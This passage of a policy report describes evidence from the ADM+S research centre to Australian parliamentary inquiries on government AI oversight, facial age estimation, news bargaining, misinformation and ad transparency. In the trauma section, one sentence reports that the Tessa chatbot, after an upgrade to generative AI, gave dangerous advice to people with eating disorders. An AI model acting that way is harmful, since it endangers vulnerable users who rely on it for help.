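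They also complained about the number of documents. The policy used different categories from those in the national AI ethics principles, in the framework federal and state ministers had agreed in June 2024, and in the proposed mandatory guardrails. The privacy regulator, the cybersecurity agency and the education department had also each issued their own guidance.

A first policy with few duties is defensible, because agencies were still learning what AI systems they had, and a long list of duties might have led them to fill in forms rather than take care. This argument is weakest for the register, because an agency needs to know what systems it has before it can manage any of the risks.

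#### A common baseline, and someone to enforce it

Weatherall and colleagues wanted a single set of minimum requirements for all federal agencies, much stronger than those in the policy. Most of these would have come from the guardrails. A coordinating body would have the power to impose the requirements and check that agencies met them.

They suspected that the policy was weak because nobody in government had the power to strengthen it. The Digital Transformation Agency could only advise, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman could investigate an agency but not direct how it used AI. Canada's directive, by contrast, rested on specific powers of its Treasury. They thought Parliament might have to create such powers if no Australian body had them, and saw a law on the guardrails as the opportunity. The government has since dropped the guardrails, but ministers could still address the missing power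 without regulating private companies.

The authors did not want to move all the expertise into one body, because much of it was already spread across departments. But they wanted that body to have the "final word", which would presumably mean overruling departments on their own programmes. The submission does not discuss how ministers would react to that.

#### Who has a say in the design

The authors were asked about the public service's own capabilities and focused on its dependence on contractors. When an agency buys a system, the supplier makes many of the design decisions, and the people affected may have no say in them. The authors recommended involving those people from when the problem is first defined through to oversight, and paying for the interpreters, technology and other support this requires. They also cited a proposal by Michele Gilman, an American law professor, for a law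 that would require and fund participation. The government included consulting stakeholders in its voluntary AI standard but left it out of its proposed guardrails.

#### Disability, environment and trauma

In the New South Wales study, accessibility for people with disability was the second least common requirement agencies used when assessing a system. This may be partly because some of the systems were internal, but public servants can have disabilities too. Weatherall and colleagues wanted every assessment of an AI system to cover disability discrimination.

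The environmental section was more practical than the centre's evidence to the Senate. Federal agencies had to report their greenhouse emissions, but not yet the "scope 3" emissions of their suppliers, which would usually include those from a data centre's electricity. The authors suggested that agencies use their buying power now, by asking suppliers to estimate a system's carbon and other impacts and choosing the least harmful service available. This would not require a new law, but suppliers would need to have the figures, and the authors acknowledged that tracking impacts through the supply chain was difficult.

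The section on trauma described how past harm can affect a person's dealings with officials, even decades later. One person becomes aggressive and loses access to a service, while another shuts down and misses the deadline for a document. An automated system that treats silence as non-compliance could easily make things worse for the second person. The centre had developed a toolkit for designing systems with such people in mind. It also mentioned Tessa, a chatbot that was upgraded to generative AI and then gave dangerous advice to people with eating disorders.

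### The committee's report

The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in February 2025. The Parliament of Australia's introduction to the report lists the New South Wales inquiry among earlier work on the subject. According to ADM+S's own records, the committee cited the centre on stakeholders' concerns and the current regulatory framework.

GovTech Review's *Audit Committee recommends whole-of-government framework for AI use* (2025) reports the main point that the committee and the centre have in common. The recommended framework resembles the common baseline that the centre wanted, but perhaps only loosely. Australia already had a national framework on AI in government, agreed by every state and territory, and the centre complained that it was not binding. Another framework would meet the centre's request only if somebody could enforce it.

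The committee also wanted detailed questions about AI in the annual census of public servants, according to GC News' *Report on use of AI in the public sector*. The centre had not asked for this, though it relates to the same lack of information. The census could show how many staff use AI and how well they understand it. It would not produce a list of systems, and questions only about AI would miss automated systems that don't use it, as Robodebt didn't.

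### The 2026 federal inquiries

Two federal inquiries in 2026 also dealt with AI, one by a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and one by the Senate into AI and data centres. Whether ADM+S took part in either is unconfirmed. Its documented submission on data centres went to a New South Wales committee.

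## What has ADM+S told Parliament about digital platforms, misinformation and privacy?

The centre gave its fullest evidence on digital platforms to the Joint Select Committee on Social Media and Australian Society, which Parliament appointed in May 2024. Parliament of Australia's *Introduction* sets out the committee's terms of reference, which included age checks for children, Meta's decision to stop paying news publishers, journalism's role in countering misinformation, and the algorithms that influence what Australians see. ADM+S replied in June with Submission 120, by James Meese of RMIT and 17 other contributors. The submission mostly summarises the centre's research and makes few proposals.

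Some contributors also gave evidence in other capacities. Daniel Angus and colleagues at QUT made a separate submission, which according to QUT (2024) recommended protecting children within the digital environment rather than from it. Timothy Graham testified on 1 October 2024, but the committee's final report describes Graham as a QUT academic and does not mention ADM+S.

### Checking age from a face

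In mid-2024 the government was about to trial age checks for pornography and was considering a minimum age for social media. ADM+S told the committee that software for estimating age from faces was unreliable and biased. Zahra Stardust, a research fellow at the centre, had led a study that ran a leading neural network on 10,139 images of faces. The network was most accurate for faces in the "Caucasian" category and least accurate for those in the "African" category. It misjudged boys more often than girls, especially at 12 and under. It generally underestimated the ages of people 26 and over, sometimes by as much as 40 years.

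If the software takes a 14-year-old for 17, the child gets in, and if it takes a 30-year-old for 15, the adult has to prove their age some other way, probably with an identity document, which not everyone has.

Another study examined age-estimating cameras that a large Australian gambling chain had installed at its venues. The developers admitted that the cameras were not very good at detecting minors. They had set the system to err on the side of caution, so people had to keep double-checking its alerts. The researchers concluded that the system was largely "performative".

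The centre's evidence from China is weaker. In 2019 China limited minors to 90 minutes of video games on weekdays, and it later used facial recognition to enforce the limit. In 2021 it cut the allowance to one hour on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. ADM+S cited a study that found no evidence that the restrictions had reduced heavy gaming, and from this the centre inferred that facial recognition had failed. But the study measured time spent playing, and a child can get around a limit without fooling a camera, for example by using a parent's account.

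Supporters of a minimum age argued that age checks did not have to be perfect. Collective Shout, which campaigns against the sexualisation of girls, told the committee that keeping out 70% or 85% of children would be better than keeping out none. Eating Disorder Families Australia said that parents were no match for the platforms' algorithms. Officials reported "vast improvements" in age-checking technology. Meta supported age checks but wanted app stores or operating systems to do them, while Snap, which owns Snapchat, wanted them done on the device.

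The last chapter of the committee's final report, *Regulation of social media platforms*, records this debate but does not cite Submission 120. On the point that age estimation may work badly for some skin tones, the chapter quotes Snap, which was quoting the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator.

The committee tabled the report in November 2024. None of its 12 recommendations backed a minimum age (FST, *Joint committee stops short of recommending social media age ban*), though the committee did recommend that the government report the results of its age-check trial to Parliament. Parliament passed a minimum age of 16 later that month. Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Facial age estimation is one method they can use. ADM+S returned to the ban in a 2025 submission to the Senate's environment and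 communications committees.

### Meta and the News Media Bargaining Code

The News Media Bargaining Code, in force since March 2021, is meant to make large platforms pay for news. It works mainly through the threat that the minister will "designate" a platform. A designated platform must negotiate with news publishers and may have to accept an arbitrator's decision if they cannot agree. Before designating a platform, the minister must consider whether it has far more bargaining power than the publishers and whether its deals with them have already contributed significantly to the industry. A platform can therefore avoid designation by signing enough deals.

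Google and Meta took that course. The journalists' union told the committee that the code had produced 30 agreements worth over A$200 million. In February 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would not renew its agreements.

ADM+S objected to the claim that Meta had "abandoned" its deals, because the agreements had simply ended and the code let Meta decline new ones. It said that if the minister designated Meta, the company would probably remove news from Facebook, as it had in Canada, where small publishers suffered most. It said larger outlets might do better, noting that downloads of an ABC app grew significantly when Meta briefly removed news in Australia in 2021.

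The centre thought the code's basic mistake was to assume that every platform consistently needs news. Google valued news more than Meta did, and Meta had lost interest in it. The deals were also secret, so editors negotiated without knowing what their competitors had received, while the platforms knew what they were paying each publisher. ADM+S asked the committee to return to the competition regulator's 2018 preliminary report on digital platforms, which had proposed regulatory oversight to make the platforms more transparent. The centre added that the government might need a different law if it wanted to force platforms to carry Australian news.

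Publishers and Meta disagreed about how much news mattered to the company. Meta said that for most users, less than 3% of the Facebook feed was news links. A University of Canberra survey found that 45% of Australians used Meta's platforms for news. Both figures can be right, because someone who sees three news links in every hundred posts may still get much of their news there.

The union also pointed out that Meta used news to train its AI, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it has no use for news. Country Press Australia said there would be fewer regional and local papers without the code. That is the best argument for keeping it, and the transparency the centre prefers would not by itself replace the money papers get through the code.

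In its October 2024 interim report, the committee named ADM+S four times in its account of this evidence (Parliament of Australia, *News Media Bargaining Code*, paragraphs 3.34, 3.38, 3.68 and 3.70). At paragraph 3.85, it also reported "the general view" that Meta would respond to designation by choosing to "remove news from Facebook as they have done in Canada". Those are the submission's exact words, though the committee did not name the centre in that sentence.

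News coverage made the centre's influence harder to see. According to ACS's *govt mulls big tech tax*, the committee found that the code had "fundamental problems", but that phrase comes from ADM+S evidence quoted at 3.38 of the committee's report.

Campbell (2024) reported in *ADM+S submission cited in Australian Government's Second Interim Report* that the committee made 11 recommendations, including a Digital Affairs Ministry, a fund to help publishers diversify their income, and other ways of raising revenue for news. Muscat (2024) reported in *Inquiry* that one of these alternatives was a levy. ADM+S had not proposed a levy, and had criticised the code for tying journalism to platforms' profits. A levy would still depend on platforms' revenue, but a company could not avoid it by losing interest in news.

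The *Coalition Members' dissenting report* shared many of the committee's concerns but complained that the government had taken no firm action against Meta. In December 2024 the government announced a News Bargaining Incentive, a charge on large platforms that they could reduce by making deals with publishers.

### Misinformation and the news media

ADM+S told the committee that news outlets both correct misinformation and spread it. Axel Bruns and a team at QUT had traced the false claim that 5G phone networks caused or worsened Covid-19 symptoms. The claim usually circulated only in small conspiracy groups until celebrities or fringe politicians endorsed it and the mainstream media, especially tabloids and entertainment outlets, covered their endorsements. Some politicians deliberately made outrageous statements to get this kind of coverage.

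Graham had analysed more than 360,000 posts on X about the 2023 referendum on the Voice, a proposed Indigenous body to advise Parliament. Rumours and unverified claims dominated the discussion. One claim was that the Uluru Statement from the Heart, the Indigenous statement that called for the Voice, was 26 pages long and contained secret demands. A Sky News host publicised the claim, and it drew wide attention when two senators repeated it. Several organisations fact-checked it, but this apparently did not slow its spread.

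ADM+S concluded that governments should look at why people spread misinformation as well as what it contains, and should find ways to hold influential people accountable for what they publish. It did not propose a law or a body to do this.

The committee cited this part of the submission three times in another chapter of the interim report, Parliament of Australia's *The changing media landscape in Australia*. It quoted the centre's criticism of journalists who take stories from social media (2.124). It also quoted the view that fact-checkers have "more of a direct impact" on misinformation than news in general does (2.143), but left out the Uluru example, in which fact-checkers seemed to have had little impact. ADM+S had not reconciled the two points either. The committee added the centre's warning that fact-checkers get most of their money from platforms and donations (2.149).

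The government introduced a misinformation bill on 12 September 2024, while the inquiry was under way. The bill would have required platforms to assess and report on the risks of misinformation, and to publish their policies for dealing with it. The communications regulator, the ACMA, could have acted where voluntary arrangements failed. Critics feared censorship, and a platform facing large fines might well remove lawful posts to be safe. An official replied that the bill covered only verifiably false content that was reasonably likely to cause serious harm. It would require platforms to remove only disinformation involving inauthentic behaviour, such as networks of bots. The government abandoned the bill in November 2024 because it lacked the votes in the Senate.

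ADM+S has no documented submission to the Senate inquiry into that bill, and its next submission on misinformation went to the Senate's climate and energy inquiry in 2025. But its evidence on the Voice and 5G suggests that the bill would have missed much of the problem. Many rumours are hard to prove false, and the bill's rules would not have applied to professional news, which had spread the 5G claim to a mass audience. The exemption was reasonable, because a regulator that polices news reports can itself threaten free expression.

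### The Ad Observatory and access to data

Facebook chooses ads for each user automatically, and often only the people it targets see them. This makes them harder for the public to check than newspaper ads, which every reader can see. The centre therefore built the Australian Ad Observatory, which relies on adult volunteers. They answer a short survey covering details such as their age and gender, and install a browser plug-in that records the text, images or video of each ad in their Facebook feed and when it appeared.

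From October 2021 to mid-2024, ADM+S collected more than 737,000 ad sightings from 1,909 people, covering over 328,000 different ads. On average, the participants saw each ad only about twice between them.

Mark Andrejevic and Chris O'Neill found more than 100 unlawful scam ads in the collection, with doctored pictures of celebrities promoting get-rich-quick schemes. Other researchers found ads for BitStarz, an online casino registered in Curaçao that could not legally operate or advertise in Australia. Facebook's policy prohibited such ads, but gaps in Australian law made it difficult to hold either company responsible. ADM+S suggested giving the ACMA power to order platforms to take down unlawful advertising, as in the EU's Digital Services Act. The nearest equivalent in the Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations* is that the government consider ways to make Australian law more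 enforceable against platforms.

The observatory also found that Facebook showed unhealthy food ads, mostly for fast food, to men aged 18 to 24 more than to any other group. In provisional research on gambling, the researchers described "bursts", sequences in which at least half the ads in one browsing session promoted a single product or type of product. They hypothesised that bursts might make up as much as 70% of the ads a user first saw after logging in.

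Meta already ran an ad library, a public archive of the ads on its platforms. A library can show that a company ran an ad, but not how often a particular person, such as a recovering gambler, saw it or what other ads they saw with it. Nicholas Carah and colleagues used donated ads to show that people saw alcohol advertising repeatedly on evenings and weekends, a pattern that ad libraries obscure. The centre also complained that these libraries were voluntary, so platforms could decide what to disclose.

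The observatory's collection proves that scam and illegal casino ads got past Facebook's checks, but it is poor evidence of how common those ads are across Australia. The observatory relied on adult volunteers, and its browser plug-in cannot record ads in the Facebook phone app.

ADM+S had asked for access to platforms' data six weeks earlier, in its submission to the Senate's AI inquiry, but did not directly repeat the request to this committee. In the earlier submission, Weatherall and colleagues also called the platforms' transparency tools inadequate and recommended further investment in research infrastructure, to build on the new, federally funded Australian Internet Observatory.

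In Recommendation 3 of its final report, the social media committee asked for laws giving independent researchers and public interest organisations "effective, mandatory data access", along with audits by regulators. This matched what the centre wanted, but the committee had heard similar arguments from others. The eSafety Commissioner, for example, said platforms were resisting outside research and Australia would probably need powers like the EU's. In the interim report, at 2.68, the committee had quoted the centre's statement that there was "very little systematic knowledge" of how platforms influence what Australians see. The committee also suggested using some of any new revenue to pay for a body to accredit researchers, according to the Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations* for that report.

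Rys Farthing of Reset.Tech Australia, which campaigns for platform regulation, thought secrecy about algorithms was not the main problem. X had published the code for its recommendation system, and TikTok let visitors inspect its code in person. Farthing wanted platforms to assess and reduce the risks of all their systems. This is a good argument against relying on published code, but researchers still need data on which ads reached which people, which code does not show.

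Data access also carries a privacy risk that donation mostly avoids, because people may never know that a platform has handed over their data, whereas the observatory's volunteers agreed to share their ads. Accreditation could reduce this risk. Britain was still working on the problem in September 2026, when a taskforce found that researchers faced significant barriers to accessing social media data, according to Smart Data Research UK's *Final report* (2026).

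### Privacy and targeted advertising

The centre's evidence on advertising also concerned privacy, because platforms use personal data to decide who sees an ad. ADM+S reported that platforms tagged young Australians, including children, as interested in harmful and addictive products. It also cited research showing that 5% of Australians bought 36% of the alcohol. If Facebook's system targets the people most likely to buy alcohol, it will tend to select those who already drink too much, even if nobody at the company intends this.

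Farthing told the committee that platforms had opposed letting Australians opt out of targeted advertising, saying they would have to charge users. Advertising does pay for free services, but Farthing pointed out that the same companies already offered an opt-out in Europe.

ADM+S has no documented submission to the Senate inquiry into the privacy bill that the government introduced in September 2024. The bill provided for a children's online privacy code, a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy, criminal offences for doxxing (maliciously releasing someone's personal data), and a duty to disclose automated decisions in privacy policies. Parliament passed it in November 2024, and the children's code is due by 10 December 2026. The act did not give Australians a right to opt out of targeted advertising.
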